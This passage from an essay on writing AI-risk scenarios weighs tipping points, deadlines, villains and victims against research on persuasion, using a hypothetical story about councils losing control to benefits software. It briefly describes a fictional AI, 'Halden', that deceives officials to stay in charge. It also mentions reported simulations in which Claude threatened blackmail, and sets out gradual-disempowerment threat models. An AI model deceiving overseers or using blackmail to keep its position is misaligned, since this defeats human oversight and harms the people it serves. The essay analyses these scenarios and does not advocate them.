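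Kopp and colleagues object that many of these supposed tipping points aren't sudden changes at a clear threshold. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. A recent review estimated, with low confidence, that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse at somewhere between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. In at least some climate models, the currents collapse in one run but not in another with identical emissions, so there may be no exact threshold.

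Their criticism of *social* tipping points applies to the council story. Large social changes can look abrupt even when they result from many events over decades, and people who attribute them to the last event overlook the others. A reader who blames the loss of the councils on the software failure of 2038 makes this mistake.

They also doubt that tipping points move people to act. They argue that fear attracts attention, but that people are more likely to act early against threats that seem certain and close. Governments tend to change policy after a crisis that everyone recognises, and a tipping point is hard to recognise even while it is happening. Kopp told Grist that there will never be a day when scientists can announce that the West Antarctic ice sheet has begun to collapse.

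There is little direct evidence on tipping-point messages. Bellamy (2023) surveyed the British public and found that few people knew much about tipping points. People doubted that humanity would respond effectively to climate change, and doubted even more that it would respond effectively to tipping points. This fits the worry that such warnings discourage people, but a survey can't show that the warnings caused the doubt. The same respondents also strongly supported every response that Bellamy asked about.

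Kopp and colleagues also describe an experiment that randomly assigned people to read about gradual climate change, about tipping points, or nothing about climate change. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the first two groups in their beliefs about whether action would work or how controllable the problem was, so the tipping-point message didn't measurably make people more fatalistic or more confident than the gradual one. Kopp and colleagues call this result equivocal, and they present their claims about fear and "doomism" as hypotheses that others should test.

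Tim Lenton, a climate scientist whose work did much to establish the idea of tipping points, rejected the criticism in an email to Grist. He said that Kopp and colleagues had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term, and that readers might wrongly conclude that tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risk. His colleagues still use it, and according to Global Tipping Points, 160 authors from 23 countries contributed to a further report on it in 2025.

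The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Kopp doesn't want scientists to keep quiet about these dangers, though he would prefer a phrase such as "potential surprises". Scientific American reports that he and his co-authors accept that tipping points can still be useful in public messages. Lenton is surely right that a climate scientist who expects an ice sheet to pass a point of no return should say so. But the existence of a threshold doesn't show that talking about it helps, and Lenton offered only his own experience as evidence that it does.

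Even a real threshold may not work like a turning point in a story. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, point out that crossing a critical threshold doesn't automatically commit the climate to tipping, because the outcome also depends on how long the overshoot lasts. A writer would therefore be wrong to say that all was lost on the day the climate crossed the threshold.

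One advantage of the payments crisis over a collapsing ice sheet is that everyone would notice it. That makes it more like the floods and heatwaves that Kopp and colleagues expect to change policy. But their argument is about crises that people live through, and a government won't respond to a fictional crisis as it would to a real one.

### What happens after the deadline

Giving a turning point a date also creates a deadline. In 2018 the IPCC reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers treated the earliest year in that range as the moment when it would be too late, and warned that the world had twelve years to avoid catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, describe how the deadline arose. Governments translated "dangerous" climate change into a temperature,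 scientists translated the temperature into a quantity of carbon dioxide, and the quantity then became the number of years left before emissions used it up.

Asayama and colleagues accept that this probably made people feel more urgency, citing the youth climate movement. But they think a deadline encourages politicians to look for extensions. A government can redefine the target to let temperatures exceed it for a while, or it can turn to solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Geoengineering would "borrow time" without reducing emissions, and someone would still have to remove the carbon later. Leaders might also use talk of an emergency to justify more authoritarian government.

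Their most relevant argument for scenario writers is that people may stop believing climate scientists when a predicted disaster doesn't arrive on time. A countdown implies a sudden disaster, but they expect the effects of climate change to be mostly intermittent, slow and gradual. Kopp and colleagues worry about the same loss of trust over the 1.5°C target, which many people now mistake for a physical tipping point. If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing obvious happens that day, scientists could lose credibility even though most of them never predicted a sudden change at that threshold.

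Other climate deadlines have already expired. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate. They warned that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". The three years ended in June 2020, and Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what its readers were supposed to do next.

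Asayama and colleagues wrote a commentary and did not test any of this on readers. A deadline can also be useful when something does end on a certain date, such as a vote on whether councils must keep trained staff. But the writer thought that even if a crisis happened, there was only a one-in-four chance it would come in 2038. If the payments arrive as usual throughout that year, some readers will conclude that the councils are safe, although officials may have overruled the software less than ever.

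### The argument that smooth decline is the unrealistic story

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the plain story, treated so far as the honest version, is less believable than one with a turning point. In *Why do we need social singularity*, he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is not how societies have usually reacted to disruptive technology.

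Jedlička's main complaint is that in both accounts each harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts this. He lists several social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual process, speed it up or stop it.

One source of a turning point is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change what happens next. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If residents became convinced that they were about to lose control of the councils, they might vote for whoever promised to stop it.

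Shared beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in the hunger strikes against AI development, in attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. He also expects a countermovement, since people whose jobs depend on AI companies will have reasons to defend them, and the two blocs could come into open conflict.

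New technology can also set off upheavals that its inventors never intended. Jedlička gives the example of the printing press, which let the ideas of the Reformation spread widely and so contributed, over a long period, to Europe's religious wars. He treats the press as a catalyst that had these effects only in combination with existing political conditions.

A single decision can set the course of a technology for a long time. The British Parliament settled a fight between railway companies over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped establish one gauge in place of more than twenty. Both were turning points, although neither was a revolt. Choices about how to train AI systems, or whether to release them openly, could have similarly lasting effects.

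Jedlička adds that political systems will adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely. Some people could also become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others could feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance.

This could cause a break that he calls a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity would occur if people expected that point and reacted strongly enough to change how AI develops. It could therefore happen before any technical breakthrough and could prevent one.

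Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. AI might also give governments new power over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off any revolution.

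They also respond to the historical cases, arguing that oppressive systems of the past still needed people to run them. That need gave those people some influence and meant that a system would eventually collapse if it failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that limit. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so a strike by benefits officers whom the council has already replaced would achieve nothing.

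Jedlička's own examples partly support this. He concedes that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had little lasting direct effect. Their riots show that people resist new machines, but not that resistance changes the outcome. A scenario in which people riot, fail and then lose their influence is still one of gradual disempowerment. The railway gauge example shows that single events can have lasting effects, but nobody had to overcome a security apparatus to pass the Gauge Act.

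His argument is more convincing about the early years. While councils still need their staff, a strike or an election can stop the software from spreading. A decisive confrontation in the council story would therefore fit more naturally around the third year, before officials have lost their leverage, and the residents might win it. A crisis near the end would make a better plot but is harder to derive from his account.

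He also cautions that the timing and form of a social upheaval are difficult to predict, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue". This is a good reason to give sudden breaks more weight, but it gives a writer no grounds for choosing 2038 or assuming that the break will be a software failure.

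### When a turning point belongs in the forecast

Both sides of this argument can be right about different writers. A turning point makes a scenario more faithful to the writer's forecast if the writer expects one, but less faithful if the writer adds it only for the plot. A writer who expects an upheaval but leaves it out to keep the story "gradual" also misleads the reader.

To apply this test, the writer can estimate what share of the futures that end in the predicted harm contain an event of this kind. In the council example, the share was 30%. Suppose, as a simplification, that readers of the crisis version come to expect a crisis in every case of erosion, and readers of the plain version expect one in none. The first group is then wrong by 70 percentage points and the second by 30, so the plain version is more faithful. If Jedlička persuaded the writer to raise the estimate to 80%,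 the errors would be 20 and 80 points, and the crisis version would be more faithful. Real readers won't be so extreme, but the same scene can still be honest in one writer's story and misleading in another's because the writers' estimates differ.

It is best to write down the estimated probability of a crisis before drafting the scene, because someone who has just spent a week writing a gripping crisis will find it easy to believe that one was likely all along.

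Next, the writer can remove the event and see whether the ending changes. In Kasirzadeh's scenario it does, because her model needs a shock to cause the final collapse. Her blackout therefore belongs there, although a cyberattack is only one form that the shock could take. In Part I of Christiano's account, there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, so a dramatic day of reckoning would contradict him. The model of Kulveit and colleagues allows for crises but doesn't need one. (The same question applies to the crash in the Citrini memo, a published scenario discussed below.)

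If the ending stays the same, as it does in the council story, the event can still reveal what has already happened, but the writer should make that clear. One sentence explaining that the benefits office had been beyond repair since the early 2030s would stop readers from thinking that the councils lost control in 2038.

The date needs its own justification, because a model can predict that something will break without predicting when. The IPCC's range of 2030 to 2052 was less exciting than "twelve years", but it reflected what the scientists believed. A writer who expects a payments crisis sometime in the 2030s can say that, or can set the story in one year and state the range beside it.

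The test also reveals a turning point that was already in the plain story. If too few people know how to run a council by the end, there must have been a last moment when enough did. The writer's model predicts that moment, which determines the outcome, but nobody in the story would notice it. A narrator could still show it to the reader, for example by describing the Friday in the early 2030s when the last official who has ever paid benefits by hand retires and her colleagues buy her a cake.

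## Adding a named antagonist

Nobody in the plain council story does anything wrong. The retiring official does her job well, and her colleagues have good reasons to buy the software. A reader who wants someone to blame for the outcome won't find anyone, so a writer may be tempted to add a culprit.

In one version, the culprit is the benefits system itself, which the writer calls Halden. It has come out of training with a goal of its own, to stay in charge of the councils. It hides the cases that would prompt officials to overrule it, and it recommends early retirement for any official who still overrules it. In another version, Halden is harmless and the culprit is Victor Crane, who runs the company that sells it. Crane's researchers warn him that councils are forgetting how to do the work. He suppresses the warning because a council that can't leave will pay more when its contract comes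 up for renewal.

Both versions end as the plain story does, with elections that no longer affect how the councils spend their money. But they give different causes, so they suggest different remedies.

| Version | Why the councils lose control | What a reader might want done |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The software is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, so one office after another adopts it | Keep trained staff, and stop rewarding councils for cutting them |
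| Scheming AI | Halden deceives officials to stay in charge | Detect the deception and install a system that doesn't deceive |
| Reckless executive | Crane hides the danger to protect his profits | Prosecute Crane and protect whistle-blowers |

If the writer believes the plain version, replacing Halden with an honest system would change very little, because the honest system would also be cheaper than the staff. Replacing Crane with a scrupulous executive wouldn't help much either, since she would still have a good product to sell.

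Suppose the writer thinks someone like Crane is essential to the erosion in only 5% of the cases where it happens (another invented figure). Removing every such executive would reduce the chance of erosion from 20% to 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. A reader of the Crane version would expect a much bigger improvement.

Adding the scheming AI also changes the kind of scenario the story depicts. Part I of Christiano's account is about institutions chasing the wrong measures, while Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. A writer who expects Part II has good reason to include Halden, but one who expects Part I and adds Halden for excitement is no longer depicting their own forecast.

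### Why a culprit might make readers care

Daniel Gilbert remarked that global warming lacks a mustache, meaning that nobody intends the harm it does. People seem to treat intended harm as worse than accidental harm of the same size. Criminal law, for example, punishes murder more severely than manslaughter, although the victim dies in both cases. It is also sensible to worry more about an enemy than about an accident, because an enemy who fails will try again and may adapt to people's defences.

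Blame also gives people a target for their anger. People who are angry with a company can boycott it, sue it or vote for someone who promises to regulate it. It is harder to be angry with a procurement process, and a reader who feels only vaguely uneasy about one may not know how to act on that feeling.

These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't show how large it is. Experiments on political stories have found that including a villain reliably changes what people think of the villain, but is much less successful at changing how worried they are or which policies they support.

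### Heroes and villains in policy stories

Much of this research uses the Narrative Policy Framework, which divides a political story into a setting, a plot, a cast of heroes, villains and victims, and a moral in the form of a policy. In *Cultural Characters and Climate Change*, Jones (2013) tested the framework on about 1,500 Americans. One group read a plain list of facts about climate change. The others read the same facts in one of three stories of about 800 words. In each story, progress on climate change had stalled, somebody was to blame and somebody else had a solution.

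The same three groups appeared in each story, one as the hero and the other two as villains. In one story, the hero was the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which promoted cap and trade, a market in emission permits. In another, it was the Club of Rome, which stood for planning by experts and promoted nuclear energy. In the third, it was the environmental group Ecodefense, which promoted renewable energy.

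The stories strongly affected how people felt about these groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, the story with Cato as its hero raised Cato's rating by 0.7 points and lowered the ratings of its two villains by 1.3 and 1.6. The Club of Rome's story raised its hero's rating by 1.2 points and lowered each villain's by about 1.5.

None of the stories changed how threatening readers thought climate change was to society by a statistically significant amount. Only the Ecodefense story made readers feel more threatened personally, and only by 0.32 points out of 10. Jones concluded that there was too little evidence of any direct effect on perceived risk.

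The stories had mixed effects on support for policies. Support for cap and trade rose by 0.78 points among people who read Cato's story. The Club of Rome's story had no measurable effect on support for nuclear energy, but it reduced support for renewable energy by 0.55 points. In that story a villain, Ecodefense, advocated renewable energy, and the text criticised both the group and the policy. A writer who blames Crane might likewise turn readers against things Crane sells, including software that councils could use safely.

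Jones attributes most of the persuasion to the heroes. People who liked the hero more also saw greater risks and gave more support to the hero's policy. But he could randomly assign only the stories, not how much people liked the hero, so some may have liked the hero because they were already worried. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a villain, because every story also had a hero and the only comparison was with a list of facts.

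The later experiment in *Fracking Bad Guys* compared a fact list with three stories about hydraulic fracturing, using a panel of 1,145 people. The stories had no direct effect on policy preferences, but they had an indirect effect through people's reactions to the villains. The villain therefore seems to have mattered more here than Jones's results would suggest.

Stories with villains get passed on much more. Gehring and Grigoletto (2025), in *Virality*, analysed 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. Tweets that cast someone as a hero were 56% more viral than comparable neutral ones, and tweets that cast someone as a villain were 152% more viral. This is a correlation, though it persisted when they accounted for who wrote the tweet and how emotional it was.

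They also ran three experiments with 3,000 people in total. A single reading of a political story changed what people believed about a character, but not their support for specific policies. People remembered the characters and their roles better, but not the objective facts. This is bad for forecast fidelity, because the Crane version might reach more readers than the plain one, but those readers might remember Crane and forget the figures on how often officials overrule the software.

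A villain can also divide an audience. USA Today reported on a related study by Jones, in which people sorted information they had read. At least for individualists and egalitarians, the results depended on whether the story fitted their worldview. If it didn't, Jones concluded, "it might as well have been a list". Individualists and egalitarians are cultural types, not political parties, so the result doesn't show that villains split readers by party, but it's easy to imagine Crane doing so. A reader who distrusts large companies may find him convincing, while one who admires entrepreneurs may decide the whole story is an attack on business.

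### Does it matter if the AI "thinks"?

Some writers worry that they accidentally create an antagonist whenever they write that an AI system "decides" or "understands" something. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes what people think about AI. The study analysed responses from 815 Americans who had no background in computer science and had passed a reading test.

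Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. Four of the five sets of articles were neutral explainers, two about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems like those used by Netflix and Amazon. For each technology, one set described it in human terms and the other avoided doing so. For example, one version mentioned that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

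The fifth set, "Doomsday", consisted of excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. One was an overview of catastrophic risks. Another was a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology. The last was a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

The table shows how the average answers changed on three five-point scales. Positive numbers mean a better opinion of AI's effect on society, more confidence in safety testing, or more agreement that humans could lose control.

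| Articles | Readers | Effect on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

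The wording made very little difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. When they combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured "no difference" by factors of between 3.8 and 9.2, including how much responsibility people assigned to the AI system when something went wrong. They counted factors above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. The remaining outcome was inconclusive.

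The Doomsday articles lowered readers' average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85 and their confidence in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factors for these changes were about 147,000 and 37.

The result on loss of control is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and found the change inconclusive. But the second set of questions was more extreme. It included whether humans might become unable to turn AI off, while the first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. That suggests the articles made them more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, although the researchers didn't test this comparison.

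Reading about an AI system that tried blackmail didn't clearly make people blame AI more. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The evidence favoured no change in the rankings of users and developers, and was inconclusive for the AI system. People who read the doomsday text may have used more human-like language about AI in a writing task. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, below their threshold for even moderate evidence.

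The experiment doesn't show that Halden would have no effect, because none of the neutral articles contained a villain, and a system that "thinks" about a question is very different from one that plots against the council. The Doomsday articles included something like an antagonist, but also many other alarming things. The results suggest that the plain story's writer needn't worry much about an occasional "the software decides", at least for readers who see it once. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

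### Harm that doesn't depend on the culprit

The strongest objection to both Halden and Crane comes from the theory behind slow erosion, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch set out in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

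In Critch's main example, a story called "The Production Web", companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. They also supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

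He then tells the story again with different culprits. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original, companies abandoned the banks for digital currencies. Governments in this version demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time because competition keeps pushing companies towards faster production, no matter who goes first.

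This is why stopping one company or one AI system may not be enough. If a court shut down Crane's company, its rivals would bid for the contracts. A council that refused to buy from any of them would have higher costs than its neighbours, which its leaders would have to explain at the next election. Critch wants researchers to look for such pressures outside the usual "cast" of agents in stories about the future.

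He still thinks the agents matter. He describes two complementary approaches and considers both valuable and arguably necessary. One is to make sure that each AI system and company has strong preferences against pushing humans aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

An AI system's goals still matter in Critch's story, which depends partly on the first kind of failure. The companies' real objectives, which are networks of parameters that nobody can read, turn out to conflict with human survival. If every system faithfully served human owners who needed to eat and breathe, those owners would have good reason to intervene before the water ran out. They might still fail, since each would lose money by acting alone.

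### The people who gain

A story with no responsible actors can also mislead. In the council story, someone signs each contract and someone earns a bonus from it. Supplier companies may lobby against a rule that would keep trained staff in place, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to influence the state. If the writer expects this lobbying but leaves it out, the forecast becomes less accurate and understates how much people's choices contribute to the loss of control.

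It also gives the people involved an excuse. An official who cuts the last training course can say that competition left her no choice, even though the neighbouring council funded its course by delaying a new car park. Pressure makes some choices harder, but not impossible. Jedlička makes this point in *Why do we need social singularity* with an image from the historian Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

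Critch's idea allows for such people if the writer describes them by their roles. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and commented on it as tkgilbert, explained that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular agents. He suggested asking whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture the regulator. These questions are about people with interests, and a writer can answer them without inventing a criminal.

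For example, the council story could include this:

> The supplier charges a fee for every decision its software makes, so its account managers encourage councils to treat overruling the software as a fault. Finance directors rarely object, because the fees are still lower than the salaries they replaced.

These people benefit from the erosion, and readers can reasonably criticise them, but nobody is hiding a report or plotting to take over. The writer can check whether a character is there as a role or as a villain by imagining a decent, competent person in the same job. Such a person, working as an account manager with the same sales targets, would probably give much the same advice. They wouldn't suppress the warning if they had Crane's job, so that part of the story depends on Crane's character.

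Roles also lower the story's probability by less. Suppose the writer expects a supplier with this kind of incentive in 90% of the cases where erosion happens, and an executive who conceals what he knows in 10%. Adding the supplier lowers the story's probability from 0.20 to 0.18, while adding the executive lowers it to 0.02.

The experiments give some reason to hope that a role can still attract blame. Jones's villains were organisations with known interests, and their ratings fell by more than a point after one story. But an organisation may hold attention less well than a person, since Gehring and Grigoletto found that human characters made tweets more viral. Readers may also treat the supplier as the only culprit and want to replace it with another supplier.

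A writer who wants to keep Crane can deal with this by letting him lose. A whistle-blower exposes him in the eighth year, he goes to prison, and a conscientious successor publishes all the company's research. The councils read it and agree that it is worrying, but they renew their contracts because they can no longer afford to rehire the staff.

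## Adding a vivid victim

A writer who would rather not invent a culprit can still show the harm happening to somebody. Suppose the council story follows Edith Marlow, who is 61 and looks after her disabled brother. In the spring of 2034 the benefits software misreads a change of address and stops her payments. She complains six times and gets a prompt, sympathetic reply each time, but the payments don't resume. The one official she reaches can't work out how to overrule the decision, and in August her landlord evicts them both.

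Adding Edith hardly lowers the story's probability. Adding a payments crisis or a dishonest executive lowers it more, because the writer expects those in only some of the futures where councils lose control. A mid-sized country has hundreds of thousands of claimants, and over fifteen years something like this will almost certainly happen to one of them. Her name and her brother don't affect the forecast, because readers know she stands for anyone in her position. Her story can still mislead them about what the harm is and how many people suffer it.

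Most writers are also too sure that Edith would make readers care more. Charities have long put one child on a poster instead of a page of figures, and early experiments seemed to show that this works. Later research has found a much smaller effect, or none.

### One girl or three million children

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to unnamed people with the same need. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the best-known test of it in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph and description of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old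 girl from Mali who might starve.

In the first experiment, people who read only the figures gave an average of $1.17, and people who read only about Rokia gave $2.83. In a later experiment with 159 people, those averages were $1.14 and $2.38. A third group in that experiment read both and gave an average of $1.43, so adding the figures removed about three-quarters of the extra money people gave when they read only about Rokia.

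Small and colleagues think that a specific person arouses sympathy automatically and that analytical thinking weakens that sympathy. People who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as those who had just answered questions about their feelings ($1.19 against $2.34). Teaching people about the effect beforehand also cut gifts to Rokia to $1.36, without significantly increasing gifts to the millions. But in that experiment, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on donations.

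Proportions may matter as well as sympathy. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) discussed four possible causes of the effect in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, and their work is among the evidence that people respond more to the share of a group in danger than to the number of people. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of millions. A single victim is her whole group, so helping her solves the entire problem. Edith is likewise the only claimant in her story, although the forecast is about a whole country.

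The comparison with Rokia has limits, because Rokia was alive when people read the letter. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people gave more to build a house for a needy family if the letter said that the family "has been selected" than if it said "will be selected", even though neither letter named the family. Readers of a forecast know that it isn't yet settled who will lose her payments in 2034. Good fiction may overcome this, since people cry over invented characters, but these experiments didn't test fiction.

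### Smaller effects in later research

Some early studies reported large gains. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes one in which people said they would give over 75% more to a sick child identified by name, age and picture, and another in which people actually gave 60% more to a victim identified by such details.

In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Squaring the correlation shows that identification explained 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. For two groups of equal size, this correlation means a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. That would be about 20 cents in the Rokia experiments, where gifts had a standard deviation of around $2.

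The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when a request for money came with a photograph of a single child who was poor through no fault of their own. Edith is also poor and blameless, but she is 61 and no one is asking for money on her behalf.

Maier and colleagues (2023) then tried to replicate the Rokia study and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with a partial eta squared (roughly the share of variation that identification explains) of 0.000 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. The value in the first Rokia experiment was 0.06, twenty times the top of that interval, but the 0.0025 from Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis lies just inside it. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but it can't rule out one as small as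 the meta-analysis found.

Maier and colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data, allowing for journals' likely preference for positive results. Their estimate of the correlation fell to 0.002, and the data favoured "no effect" by a factor of about 15. But Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method's assumptions can pull an estimate towards zero twice, so a result near zero doesn't prove there is no effect.

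There is better evidence that the number of victims matters. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, suggests that people help less as the group in need grows. That is a reason to write about one claimant instead of fifty, but it doesn't show that giving her a name and a brother adds much. A writer who adds Edith should expect at most a small gain in sympathy.

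### Making the reader the victim

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about a policy failure happening to them. Participants first answered questions about their own lives. An AI system used the answers to write an opening event, predict how it would affect the participant and outline a plot. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. When they paused, the system offered a few words that they could accept or ignore.

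The researchers ran two experiments with American adults. In the first, with 1,007 participants, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 participants, those using the system wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

Each experiment had two control groups. One read a story on the same topic, to test whether writing about oneself works better than an ordinary persuasive text. In the science funding experiment, the story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and in the satellite experiment it was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The other group used the same AI system to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. This controlled for any effect of the writing task itself.

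Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness with questions such as whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally. They measured attitudes by asking about the policy's value, how much the government should spend on it and, in the satellite experiment, voting. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the As-If group scored than each control group.

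| Topic and measure | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding, attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites, attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount for both topics, but the gains in attitudes were very different. For science funding, the 0.16 gain had a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.32, so the true effect could be negligible.

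Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite security. Participants who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes by 0.32 compared with the story group, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. But the researchers didn't control how settled people's views were, and they used different attitude questions in the two experiments.

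Subtracting one column of the table from the other also compares the two control groups. Compared with unrelated writing, reading a story raised closeness by 0.44 for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, and changed attitudes by −0.06 and 0.13. These differences come without a significance test, and the girl with cancer benefits from science instead of suffering from its absence. Still, she is the closest match to Edith in these experiments, and people who read about her supported science funding no more than people who had written about a celebrity.

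The study provides little evidence of how long the effects last, because participants rated their own closeness and attitudes immediately after the task, and the researchers didn't check what anyone thought a month later or how they voted. The closeness and attitude questions also didn't measure how *likely* participants thought the funding cuts or the cyberattack were. Participants may have come to think these events much more likely, as the earlier experiments on imagining an event would suggest, or their estimates may not have changed. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the system could make a manufactured risk feel as personal as a real one.

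Science funding and satellites are also only analogues for AI risk. A satellite attack starts on a particular day, and people notice when their cards stop working. Cuts to training grants are slower, but the government can reverse them by restoring the money. A slow-erosion scenario has neither a first day nor such an obvious remedy. It is also hard to guess which of the two topics such a scenario would resemble. AI is constantly in the news, so many people may have settled opinions about it, but few will have thought about who could still run a benefits office in 2040.

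The satellite stories worked partly by showing people what they already depended on. About 35% of the comments on what had been effective mentioned everyday dependence or a vulnerability the participant hadn't noticed. One person realised, while describing an evening out, "that a lot of what I use works on these systems." The council story also concerns a dependence that people overlook, so this may be the most useful finding for its writer.

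### Details to doubt and a policy to forget

Two of the participants' complaints apply to Edith. One was that they didn't believe some of the concrete details. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. Some thought nobody with a serious illness would wait that long, and others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable."

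Disbelief didn't prevent the effect overall, since such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more. But the complaints show how a reader might dismiss the council story over a detail the forecast doesn't need. Someone who has worked in a benefits office may know that a change of address couldn't stop a payment and conclude that the writer knows nothing about councils.

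The other complaint was that personal trouble drew attention away from the policy question. In the science experiment, about 13% of the comments on what had failed came from people who had focused on their own predicament and paid less attention to funding as a public issue. In the satellite experiment, in about 17% of such comments, people said the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how a policy could prevent it.

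Political scientists had noticed something similar in television news. A report on poverty can describe the national trend, which researchers call thematic framing, or follow one poor family, which they call episodic framing. Iyengar (1990), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, found that people who saw poverty in general terms tended to hold society responsible, while people who saw a particular poor person tended to see the cause in that person. Iyengar (1996) later argued that television's reliance on single cases hides the connection between a problem and what political leaders did about it.

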